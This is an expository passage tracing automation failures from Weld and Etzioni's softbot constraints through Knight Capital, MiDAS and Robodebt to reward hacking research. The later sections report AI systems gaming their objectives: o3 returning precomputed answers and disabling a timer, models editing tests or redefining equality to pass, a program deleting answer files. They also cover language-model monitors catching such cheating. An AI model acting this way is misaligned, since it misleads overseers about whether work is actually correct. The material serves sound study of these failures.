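- **dont-disturb(C)**: if C is true in W₀, it must be true in every state from W₁ to Wₙ.
- **restore(C)**: if C is true in W₀, it must be true in Wₙ, unless the goal itself requires C to be false.

The user could protect the documents by requiring that every file be either on tape or still on the disk. Before adding an action to the plan, the planner checks each of the action's effects against this constraint. Deleting paper.tex would violate the constraint, so the planner has to try one of four repairs.

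| Repair | What the planner does | Deleting paper.tex |
|---|---|---|
| Disavow | Keeps the action because the troublesome effect was already true at the start | Unavailable, because the file exists at the start |
| Confront | Keeps the action and prevents the circumstances in which it has that effect | Unavailable, because deletion always removes the file |
| Evade | Keeps the action and adds steps so that the constraint still holds afterwards | Copies the file to tape, then deletes it |
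| Refuse | Drops the action and looks for another way | Deletes a file that is already on tape, for example |

The plan thus grows from one step to two, but it frees the same space and loses nothing. If no repair makes the plan safe, the softbot must refuse the order, because dont-disturb constraints take priority over the user's goal.

Restore constraints have lower priority than the goal. Suppose a user wants to print a compressed file and has also asked the softbot to leave files as it found them. The planner first plans to uncompress and print the file, then adds a step to compress it again. If the planner can't find a way to restore the file, the softbot prints it anyway. This method can miss a tidier plan because the planner chooses how to reach the goal before it plans the cleanup. Weld and Etzioni hadn't met this problem in the cases they tried, mainly because most actions on a computer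 are easy to reverse.

Each check takes little computation, with time proportional to the number of the action's effects multiplied by the length of the constraint. Writing the constraints is harder, because each protects only what its author thought to mention. A command that empties paper.tex but leaves a file of that name on the disk would satisfy the constraint and free nearly as much space as deleting the file, but it would destroy the manuscript. The user could add a constraint protecting the contents of files, but the softbot might then move the manuscript to a colleague's disk and fill that one up. The notation also lets a user forbid any change to a given kind of fact, but an agent forbidden to change anything couldn't free any disk space.

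Somebody also has to list each action's effects, because the planner can check a constraint only against the changes in its description of the action. Weld and Etzioni assumed that the softbot had complete and correct information about the starting state, that nothing else changed the world while it worked, and that every action had predictable results. On a company's computer, deleting an old folder might stop the payroll program from running. If nobody had recorded that connection, a constraint protecting the payroll wouldn't stop the planner from deleting the folder.

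Some harms are a matter of degree. Weld and Etzioni observed that making an omelette requires breaking some eggs, and that the question is how many. One answer is to score every outcome and have the planner find the plan with the best score, but in the worst case the planner must examine every possible plan. The score also has to include everything people care about, so the original problem remains. Researchers later analyzed mathematically what happens when an objective leaves something out.

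Asimov's law also covers harm through inaction. Weld and Etzioni considered having an agent stop other people from breaking the constraints, but they expected users to find this extremely annoying. The agent might also turn down useful work and spend all its time looking for dangers to prevent.

The kettle shop's clerk did not need such a list to see that the shop should stop selling a kettle whose handle came off. But someone writing a constraint has to anticipate the problem and state it in terms that the planner can test. This is much easier in a narrow setting with a few reversible actions than in one where an agent can send messages, spend money and change other people's records.

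### Shneiderman and Maes on delegation

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, doubted that people should hand over goals in this way. He debated Maes twice in early 1997, at conferences on user interface design, and *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended what he called direct manipulation, in which the user sees the available objects on the screen, acts on them by pointing, sees the result within a tenth of a second, and can reverse it. Dragging a file to another folder is an example.

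Shneiderman demonstrated a display that a juvenile justice department used to examine its records, with a point for each of 4,700 young offenders. The department was supposed to decide on a treatment plan within 25 days, and the display showed far more cases over the limit than its staff had expected. It also showed yellow lines that the researchers first took for a bug. Each line turned out to be a group of young people from the same county, brought in on the same day for possessing narcotics. Shneiderman argued that a person can spot such a pattern at a glance, but that it is hard to see how anyone could program an agent to look for it.

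His main concern was responsibility. Users who can predict what their actions will do can answer for them, but talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages people to blame the computer. In his written statement for the second debate, he also doubted that vaguely stated goals would usually get people what they wanted (Maes, Shneiderman and Miller, 1997, *Intelligent Software Agents vs. User-Controlled Direct Manipulation*). Weld and Etzioni's deleted documents illustrate the problem even though "below 90%" is precise, because a goal can specify one thing exactly and leave the rest unspecified.

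Maes replied that people had too much to do and too little training to control everything themselves, so they had to delegate some of the work. Twenty years earlier, a typical user had been a professional whose computer held only the files they had put there. By 1997, untrained people were using the web, which changed constantly and had no overall structure to display. She compared delegating to taking a car to a mechanic. She wouldn't want to repair the engine herself even if her car had a perfect interface for it, and she didn't mind leaving the details to somebody else if the result was satisfactory.

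Her laboratory's Kasbah system put this into practice. A student selling a U2 album could tell an agent to ask $12, go no lower than $9, and hold out until near the end of a two-month limit. The agent then negotiated with buyers or their agents. The laboratory had tested the system with 200 people and was preparing a trial for 15,000. The owner set the price limits and bargaining style in advance, so the agent had much less freedom than a softbot told to clear a disk.

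Both of them softened their positions. Shneiderman said he would "concede half a point" on software that adapts to its user. He accepted adaptation that users don't see, such as a car engine adjusting to the temperature, as long as what they do see stays predictable. He also favoured more automation if it left people in control and responsible for the result.

Maes said agents complemented direct manipulation and couldn't replace it. She said users had to be able to understand and bypass an agent, and people should take responsibility for what their agents did. Shneiderman welcomed this as a change of mind. Two years earlier, in an interview archived by Elon University, Maes had said she didn't think better interfaces would solve the problem of complexity. But her written statement for the second debate still predicted that direct manipulation would "have to give way to some form of delegation",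 so she may have changed her mind less than Shneiderman thought. Horvitz, another computer scientist, later built on their common ground with Lookout, a scheduling system that combined automated services with direct manipulation.

Neither speaker presented a test comparing how people did the same task with and without an agent. Shneiderman ended by asking researchers on all sides to run such studies. His claim that people switch off automatic systems they can't predict fits Bainbridge's night-shift operators but not Skitka's students, who often followed a computer aid's mistakes.

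Maes pointed out that the two also had different tasks in mind. When an audience member asked about cockpits and medical systems, where a mistake could be serious, she said that she had worked on problems where errors did little harm, because it would be very hard to build agents that were always right. An agent that suggested the wrong web page wasted a moment of its user's time, and one that bargained badly over the U2 album could lose its owner $3.

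## 2010 to 2023: automated rules that acted at scale without a person checking

Maes's software agents could lose their owners a few dollars at most. Over the next two decades, companies and governments gave far greater powers to simpler programs that followed written procedures. Three of these programs, one that traded shares and two that recovered welfare money, did great damage without any intelligence, and official investigators later worked out how.

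Multiplying the earlier count of bad outcomes by the cost of each one gives a rough formula for the harm a system does before someone notices a fault:

harm = cases per hour × share wrong × hours to detection × cost per wrong case

Suppose a clerk handles 10 cases an hour and gets 2% of them wrong, and each mistake costs $50. If a supervisor notices after eight hours, the mistakes have cost 10 × 0.02 × 8 × $50 = $80. A system that handles 10,000 cases an hour with the same error rate loses $80,000 in that time. Somebody would have to catch the fault within about 29 seconds to keep the loss to $80.

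The system has also done the work of a thousand clerks, who would have made $80,000 worth of mistakes between them. Speed leaves less time to learn from the first mistake before the system repeats it, but it doesn't make each case more expensive. At least one of a thousand clerks would probably question a bad rule, whereas a program applies it to everyone.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. Its order router, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. On the morning of 1 August 2012, SMARS turned 212 small orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes.

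*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, traces the 2012 failure to a router function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg sent small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the code and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

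In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at small investors. Its programmers reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg to activate the new code. A technician then copied the code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August, the flag started the new function on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth. With no working counter, Power Peg did not detect when an order was complete, so it kept trading.

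By the time Knight stopped the router, it had accidentally bought about $3.5 billion of some shares and sold about $3.15 billion of others. It lost more than $460 million, or roughly $10 million for each minute of the fault. In 37 stocks, the price moved by over 10% while Knight's trades made up more than half the volume, so some other investors paid more than they otherwise would have, and some paid less.

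Knight did not require a second technician to check the copying, and the SEC concluded that a simple double-check could have prevented the whole event. No person had warned about this particular fault, but from 8:01 that morning, before the market opened at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

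Once trading began, senior staff saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't show the limit, gave no alarm, fell behind when trading was heavy, and couldn't stop orders. In one attempted repair, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which set off Power Peg on those as well. They had to take over a failing system in an emergency with very little information, as Bainbridge had described, while it made about 1,500 trades a second.

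Bainbridge had wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that develop in seconds, and US regulators already required one. The SEC had adopted its market access rule in November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, in which many firms' trading programs reacted to one another. The rule required brokers to have controls that block orders above preset limits. Knight had no such limit for the firm as a whole. In October 2011 it had lost nearly $7.5 million when another of its systems traded on leftover test data, but it fixed only that system and didn't consider whether others could send out bad orders. The SEC (2013) announced a $12 million penalty against Knight, the first under the rule.

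### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, for unemployment benefits in October 2013. The system looked for discrepancies between employers' wage records and people's claims, decided whether each claimant had committed fraud, and collected money from those it decided had. A judge of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence" in a December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. It ran on branching lists of if-then rules, which the agency called logic trees.

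When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. It treated anyone who didn't reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, as having committed fraud. Some multiple-choice answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if the claimant had indicated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS had no way to establish. The system usually made its findings overnight and sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days or pay, MiDAS took their tax refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

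Treating silence as guilt was especially unreliable because many of these people had stopped claiming benefits. Patti Jo Cahoo's benefits ended in June 2013, and the questionnaire appeared in her online account the following May. She had been deleting the agency's emails because she no longer wanted anything from it. In 2015 the agency billed her $34,475, including $28,380 in penalties. Another plaintiff's questionnaire went to her old address. MiDAS then decided three fraud cases against her, each within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. She told the court she had misreported her wages by mistake, though she had also admitted fraud in a settlement with the agency. A conscientious examiner might have struggled to tell whether it was a mistake or fraud, but could have asked her.

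The agency's consultants, CSG, had proposed that MiDAS recommend a decision and an examiner review it. They also urged the agency to "reverse the current Agency culture", in which staff used their judgement and hesitated to find fraud because the penalty seemed too harsh. Under CSG's plan, an examiner who disagreed with the computer would have needed a manager's approval. Skitka's students usually followed their computer aid's wrong instructions even without such an obstacle, so this kind of review might not have stopped many false findings. Staff who did decide cases used the same logic trees, which left them little room for judgement.

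According to the court's 2021 opinion in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*, Stephen Geskey, an attorney at the agency and one of the defendants, had earlier advised against using the logic trees to find fraud, but his advice "went unheeded". It is unclear which director he told. The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015, after staff reported that the system was finding fraud too often. That November, the US Department of Labor formally found that the practice had broken federal rules.

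Estimates of how often MiDAS was wrong vary with the cases reviewed. It flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015, and a state review of some of them found 93% of the findings wrong, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency then went through about 28,000 more cases from the same period, and its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reports that by May 2017 it had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. Neither figure is an error rate for the whole system, but both are very high for a process that accuses people of fraud.

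The flagged cases came to roughly 80 a day, which a roomful of clerks could manage. The damage here came from the share of findings that were wrong, the 22 months they continued, and the serious harm per case. Some of the people who sued lost their homes to foreclosure, and others lost their cars, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Michigan's highest court ruled 4–3 that about 40,000 workers could sue the state, according to Bloomberg Law's *Workers Can Sue Michigan Over Bogus Unemployment Fraud Findings* (2022).

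Claimants could appeal, but many learned of the finding only after the deadline had passed, as the lower court in Cahoo's case noted. In 2023 a federal appeals court held that two of the agency's supervisors were immune from the claims of the four remaining plaintiffs, who had all been given notices and a chance to appeal before they lost any money (FindLaw, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

### Robodebt and the average fortnight

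For claimants whose earnings the agency couldn't confirm, CSG also recommended the shortcut of spreading their income evenly over the period. Australia based a national debt-recovery scheme, commonly known as Robodebt, on the same shortcut.

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. The tax office had records only of what an employer had paid over a longer period, often the whole year. Robodebt divided that total equally among the fortnights in that period. If the average was higher than the earnings a person had reported for a fortnight on benefits, the system treated them as overpaid.

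Take someone who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights out of work |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Earnings per fortnight after averaging | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefits | None claimed | Claimed, with earnings correctly reported as zero |

Both rows correctly total A$26,000 for the year, but the second row shows A$1,000 of income in each of the 13 fortnights when this person had none. Suppose, for simplicity, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The person was correctly paid the full A$500 in each of those fortnights and owes nothing. But using the averaged income, the system calculates that they were entitled to only A$50, so it records an overpayment of A$450 for each fortnight and a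 total debt of A$5,850. Robodebt could add a 10% penalty, raising the bill to A$6,435.

Income averaging is safe for people who earn the same amount every fortnight, but they are less likely to need benefits. It was particularly bad for students because the Australian tax and academic years don't coincide, as a researcher who reported to the public inquiry explained in The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*.

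The inquiry, a Royal Commission, described the earlier system in an overview reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government had matched tax and benefit records for years, but a discrepancy only prompted a person to review the case. Each year, compliance officers took the 20,000 or so cases most likely to involve a large overpayment. They read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that didn't settle the matter, asked the employer for details. They sometimes used averaging, but only in limited circumstances and often after the recipient had agreed that it matched what they earned.

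Robodebt removed most of this work. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in how the scheme's main online phase calculated debts and notified people of them. A Senate committee observed in the Parliament of Australia's *Data matching* that the department had largely outsourced the checking to recipients. They had to produce payslips up to five years old, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters so that people would have to reply online.

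From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, about the number of cases its officers had previously reviewed in a year. In trials, only about 40% of people had made contact, so officials could have expected to average the earnings of most of the rest. By late January 2017, the system had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those it had dealt with.

People objected to Robodebt earlier and more often than they did in the other two cases. In 2014, before the scheme existed, lawyers at the Department of Social Services advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The next year's cabinet proposal didn't mention averaging and falsely stated that the government's method of assessing income wouldn't change. By December 2016, newspapers had reported many cases of people with demonstrably wrong debts, and the national council of welfare organisations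 had written to the minister to explain the error.

The government kept averaging incomes for nearly three more years. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against government, reported in April 2017 that the system's rules reflected the law. Later, tribunal members set aside individual debts because an average couldn't prove what somebody had earned. The Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, corrected those cases and went on averaging for everyone else. In August 2018 an outside law firm sent a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and officials never had it finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after its Solicitor-General advised that doing so couldn't establish a debt.

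The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It cleared four other people.

The formula above counts the hours until someone notices a fault, but not the hours the system keeps running after that. People outside the government had identified Robodebt's error within about three months of the full launch. According to figures in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the scheme carried out 220,439 reviews before 2017 and about 929,000 afterwards, so roughly four-fifths came after the problem was public.

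The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off another A$1.751 billion in debts. It had expected the package that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

The calculation was just as unlawful when staff did it by hand in the 2015 pilots, so it is debatable how much of the blame automation deserves. But automation made the plan feasible. The original proposal covered 866,857 discrepancies, which would have taken the compliance officers 43 years at their old pace. The officers would also have spoken to thousands of people with good explanations, although the later history suggests that their superiors might have ignored them.

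The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that agencies that automate decisions explain the process in plain language, give people a clear way to seek a review, and publish the rules for independent experts to examine. It also suggested a public body to audit such systems, but it didn't call for an end to automated decisions.

### Where machines do better

Human judgement causes harm too, and in many settings a fixed rule makes fewer mistakes. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) combined the results of 136 studies that compared experts' predictions about human health and behaviour with those of formulas. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while the experts did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In the rest, the two were about equally accurate.

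This pattern held regardless of the experts' experience. They did worse relative to the formulas when the information included an interview, which suggests that meeting a person does not always improve a decision about them. A formula gives the same answer whenever the facts are the same, while an expert may be tired or give too much weight to a vivid detail.

However, these comparisons tested only how to combine information. People had already chosen the question and gathered the facts, and researchers could check each prediction against what happened. Averages are also a poor guide to rare cases. A clerk might approve refunds no more accurately than a formula, but if the clerk also reports that a kettle has scalded a child, that report would matter more to the shop than a small improvement in accuracy.

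Driverless cars provide stronger evidence, because they can kill people. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in American cities, has reported that over tens of millions of miles its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. These are the company's own analyses, but if they are right, bringing back human drivers to exercise judgement would cause many more injuries.

The cars still make some alarming mistakes. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software after its cars drove past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing. An attentive human driver knows to wait, because children may be about to cross the road. As with the computer aid in Skitka's experiment, a system can reduce total errors and still get some cases wrong that an attentive person would get right.

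Each of the successful systems had a fairly narrow task and an outcome that somebody measured soon enough for the result to be useful. A prediction turns out right or wrong, and a crash is hard to miss. MiDAS, by contrast, had to judge what people had intended, and the agency learned how often it was wrong only by reopening old cases. Robodebt never had the one fact it needed for its seemingly narrow task, which was how much people had earned in each fortnight. If someone couldn't find an old payslip and paid a debt they didn't owe, the records would show a successful recovery.

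Knight fits the pattern less well. Its router had a narrow task, and the firm could measure its losses in dollars and see them within minutes. But the firm had no limit that would stop the router automatically. Quick feedback helps only if a person or a system can act on it as fast as the failure unfolds.

Three cases can't establish a rule, but how long a faulty system runs may also depend on who pays for its mistakes. Knight was losing $10 million a minute of its own money and had every reason to stop the router as soon as it could. The router ran for 45 minutes. In Michigan and Australia, wrong findings cost claimants money and brought some in for the government, at least until the courts intervened. Australia's system, which was supposed to save the government A$1.7 billion, ran for four years.

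## 2016 onwards: learning systems that meet a goal by unforeseen methods

Knight's router and the two benefit systems followed rules that people had written, and investigators could later identify the rule or code at fault. By 2016, researchers were training systems whose methods nobody had written, mainly through reinforcement learning. In this technique, a program begins by acting mostly at random, and a second program gives each attempt a number, called the reward. The training software then adjusts the first program to make it more likely to repeat whatever led to a high reward and less likely to repeat whatever led to a low one. After thousands or millions of attempts, the program may be extremely good at collecting reward.

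Whether a learning system becomes good at its job depends on what its reward measures. Winning at checkers is easy to define, but for most work people have to choose a measurable substitute for what they want, which researchers call a proxy objective.

### A boat race and a sorting program

In the computer game CoastRunners, players race boats and score points by hitting targets along the course. The game doesn't directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company trained an agent to maximise the score, assuming that a high score would reflect good racing. The agent learned to turn in a large circle in an isolated lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent scored 20% more on average than human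 players.

Awarding points for intermediate steps can help a program learn to reach a distant goal, but it can also change which strategy is best, as DeepMind (2020) pointed out. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small mistake in assigning these points can have this effect. In its main example, reaching the real goal earns a large reward but puts the agent back in a state that takes a very long time to leave. Suppose the goal gives 100 points and the agent can reach it once every 1,000 turns, an average of 0.1 points a turn. If the designer also gives 5 points for each turn spent in the last state before the goal, the agent earns about fifty times as many points by staying there forever.

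*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects similar stories from researchers who use a search modelled on evolution. The computer makes many random variants of a candidate solution, keeps the ones that score best, and varies those again. GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software this way, scores each variant by the number of tests it passes. MIT Lincoln Labs gave it a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg changed the program to return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contains nothing out of order.

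In another experiment with GenProg, a program's score depended on how closely its output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. One candidate program deleted the files. Because of how the test was written, it and all the other candidates then got perfect scores.

The collection can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because its organisers picked 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions as a "greatest hits". They thought the most common source of surprise in their field was probably a gap between what researchers meant to reward and what they actually rewarded. Samuel had assured Wiener that a machine is not a genie, but Lehman and colleagues compared their results to stories in which a genie grants a request literally, in a way nobody expected.

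The problem also occurs outside games and laboratory software. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Rogero (2026) gives a medical example. Researchers trained models to detect pneumonia in chest scans, but the models learned to recognise scans from hospitals where pneumonia was common. They performed much worse on unfamiliar scans.

### When the job gets done and something else breaks

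The boat and the sorting program are cases of specification gaming, which many researchers call reward hacking. Neither did the intended job. The planner that deleted a manuscript did free the disk space, so the loss of the manuscript was a side effect.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) treats side effects and reward gaming as separate problems. A robot that knocks over a vase while carrying a box across a room has met its goal but caused a side effect. A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess games its reward if it disables its own camera, because the room is still dirty. At the kettle shop, an agent that closed complaints unread would be gaming its target. If it sent every complaining customer three free kettles, the customers might be delighted, but the cost to the shop would be a side effect.

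The distinction affects how a supervisor checks the work. The supervisor can usually detect gaming by looking at the job itself, such as by opening a few closed complaints, but has to look at everything else to find a side effect. Some cases involve both, as when GenProg's candidate got a perfect score by destroying the answer files.

### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Leaving something out of an objective can lead to either problem. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out mathematically when the omission is certain to do harm. They describe the world by L attributes that cover everything a person values. The person's utility, U, rises with each attribute. Resources are limited, which they write as C(s) ≤ 0, where s is the state of the world and C also rises with each attribute, so at the limit more of one attribute means less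 of another. Each attribute has a minimum value. The machine is given a proxy objective that depends on only J of the attributes, fewer than L, and maximizes it.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. The proof is that if a missing attribute were still above its floor, the machine could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the proxy counts. That would increase the proxy, so the state would not be final.

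Suppose the kettle shop has 10 staff hours a day for complaints. It spends x hours replying quickly and y hours finding out what went wrong, so x + y = 10. Customers value both, and the first hours on each do more good than later ones, so let the true value be √x + √y. The manager measures only the speed of replies, so the proxy is √x. An agent in charge of the schedule starts at x = 2 and moves hours from investigation to replies to raise the proxy.

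| Hours on speed (x) | Hours on investigation (y) | Proxy (√x) | True value (√x + √y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The proxy rises throughout, and the true value rises at first, so a manager who checked after the first three hours had moved would have good reason to be pleased. Beyond x = 8, the customers are worse off than when the agent started. Moving the last hour raises the proxy by 0.16 and lowers the true value by 0.84.

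The damage stops at 3.16 because the shop can't spend less than zero hours on investigation. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem deals with worlds where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any level of utility u, however low, the machine will eventually push utility below u if the floor is low enough and the trade-offs meet one condition. The condition is that for every u, the states that are both possible and worth at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Choosing the J attributes more carefully doesn't help, because under this condition every incomplete proxy has the same outcome.

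They illustrate this with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the variety of content and the well-being of the community, but include only the first two in the proxy. Total utility rises, levels off, and then falls quickly. The same eventually happens with any other pair.

These assumptions are demanding. The machine must keep optimising without limit while nobody intervenes, and the things people value must compete for the same resources. In many jobs, the measured and unmeasured parts improve together over the range that matters, and an agent told to clear a queue by Friday will stop on Friday. The theorem identifies conditions under which harm is certain, but does not estimate how often real systems meet them.

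*Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* examines when raising a proxy can never lower the true objective. If the system may use any strategy, including ones that involve chance, a proxy that differs from the true objective is safe in this sense only if one of the two is constant, and a constant proxy gives the system nothing to aim at. Safe and useful pairs of proxy and objective do exist when the system has a limited set of strategies. This gives some mathematical support for restricting what an agent can do as well as what it aims for.

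One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell examined is to require the machine to leave every unmentioned attribute exactly as it was, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This requirement is close to Weld and Etzioni's dont-disturb constraint, and just as hard to specify in full.

Alternatively, a person can check the results at regular intervals and change the proxy or switch the machine off. In the kettle shop, someone who could see the true value after each hour moved would stop the agent at x = 5. This guarantees an improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. Wiener reached much the same condition about speed in 1960, without the mathematics. If the machine might waste resources, the only choice that is safe in the worst case is to switch it off at once.

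### Stronger search

In the table, a weak optimiser that stopped at x = 5 would have left customers better off than a thorough one. A more thorough search is also more likely to find loopholes, which are methods that score well without doing the job. If one in every 10,000 possible methods is a loophole, a system that tries 10 methods at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding one, while a system that tries 10,000 has about a 63% chance.

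In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested this idea in four simulated environments. They wrote nine flawed proxies for the true objectives, trained agents of different sizes on them, and scored the agents on the true objectives. Some proxies included the right factors but gave them the wrong weights. Some covered only part of the area that mattered. Others measured the wrong thing, as a traffic system might if it used average speed in place of journey time. An agent with a speed target could score well by holding cars back on the slip road so that those already on the motorway went faster.

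Larger agents often scored higher on the proxy and lower on the true objective than smaller ones. In some cases the score on the true objective fell abruptly once the agent passed a certain size, so testing only smaller agents would have given no warning. One response is to limit how hard a system optimises a flawed objective. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) traces this idea through several earlier papers.

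Greater ability also helps a system find honest solutions, so the rate of gaming could rise or fall as systems improve. Newer comparisons of language models have produced conflicting results. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor generally found more gaming in more capable models, with OpenAI's GPT models as the exception. On a benchmark called SpecBench, more capable models gamed less. Rogero describes this evidence as mixed, even though Rogero's employer is known for its pessimism about advanced AI, but is more confident that the methods have become more sophisticated.

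### Coding agents that pass the tests

Companies now use reinforcement learning to train language models on programming tasks, where automatic tests can supply the reward. This puts the models in much the same position as GenProg. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluator METR, reports results from testing o3, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on software and AI-research tasks.

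In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a standard calculation. The scoring program had already computed the correct answer so it could check o3's work. o3's code found this answer and returned it. It also disabled the step that made the timer wait for the calculation to finish, so the program seemed to run almost instantly.

METR found behaviour of this kind in 0.7% of o3's runs on a large set of software tasks, though it may have missed some. The behaviour was more than 43 times as common on a set of research tasks, and on one of these o3 eventually did it in every run. METR suggests this may be because the research tasks let the model see the entire scoring program. People who attempted METR's tasks had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who cheated in a comparable way.

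Unlike the boat agent, a language model has plenty of information about what a race is for. When METR asked o3 whether its plan for the fast program adhered to the user's intention, it answered "no" ten times out of ten, though on some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". A clerk who could see that a step went against the manager's wishes would usually stop, but o3 could make the right judgement when asked without acting on it.

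METR then tried adding instructions to another task. It ran o3 with each wording 20 times and counted how often the model's first response included a plan to cheat.

| Instruction added | Share of runs with a plan to cheat |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| A request to solve the task the way its designer probably had in mind | 95% |
| A request not to cheat | 80% |
| A request not to "reward hack", in those words | 70% |
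| A statement that the work would help Alzheimer's research, with a request to take no shortcuts | 70% |

With 20 runs, each run counts for five percentage points, so the differences from 80% could easily be chance. But an instruction that reliably worked would have shown up even in a test this small.

### Impossible tasks

METR had to inspect suspicious runs by hand, and it isn't always clear whether a clever shortcut is legitimate. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided these problems in *ImpossibleBench* by building programming tasks that no honest solution can pass. They took tasks from existing benchmarks and changed the tests to contradict the written description. If a function should return 2 for a certain input, the altered test might require 3. They told the models to prioritise the description over the tests and not to change the tests, so any model that passed had broken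 the instructions.

The models could read and edit the test files and had up to ten attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks from real software projects in which one expected value in the tests was wrong. When the altered tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%, and o3 passed 49%. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong value, GPT-5 passed only 2.9%.

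Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and returned the result needed to pass it. Sometimes a model redefined "equals" so that every comparison came out true. With these methods, a model can obey an order to leave the tests alone and still defeat the order's purpose.

The figures come from tasks that are impossible to complete legitimately, so the rate in ordinary work should be much lower. But a difficult task can resemble an impossible one. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16% of successful runs on tasks requiring eight hours or more.

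Instructions had a much larger effect here than in METR's test. On the short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction. Its rate fell to 1% under the strictest instruction, which told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, rather than shape its code to pass. The strict wording lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the larger software projects, though, stricter wording lowered GPT-5's rate only from 66% to 54%.

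Zhong and colleagues then let models that found an error in the task end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for a person to step in. This cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, with a fairly small loss of performance on the normal tasks. It had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. For the two OpenAI models, at least, much of the cheating seems to have depended on being repeatedly prompted to try again with no way to refer the problem to a person, whereas the kettle shop's clerk could always go to a supervisor down the corridor.

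Restricting access to the tests also reduced successful cheating. Hiding them cut it almost to zero, but the models then did worse on legitimate tasks. Making the tests read-only restored that performance and stopped the models from editing them, though the models could still cheat in other ways. The researchers also had other language models check the transcripts for cheating. These monitors caught 86% to 89% of it on the short problems but only 42% to 65% on the larger projects.

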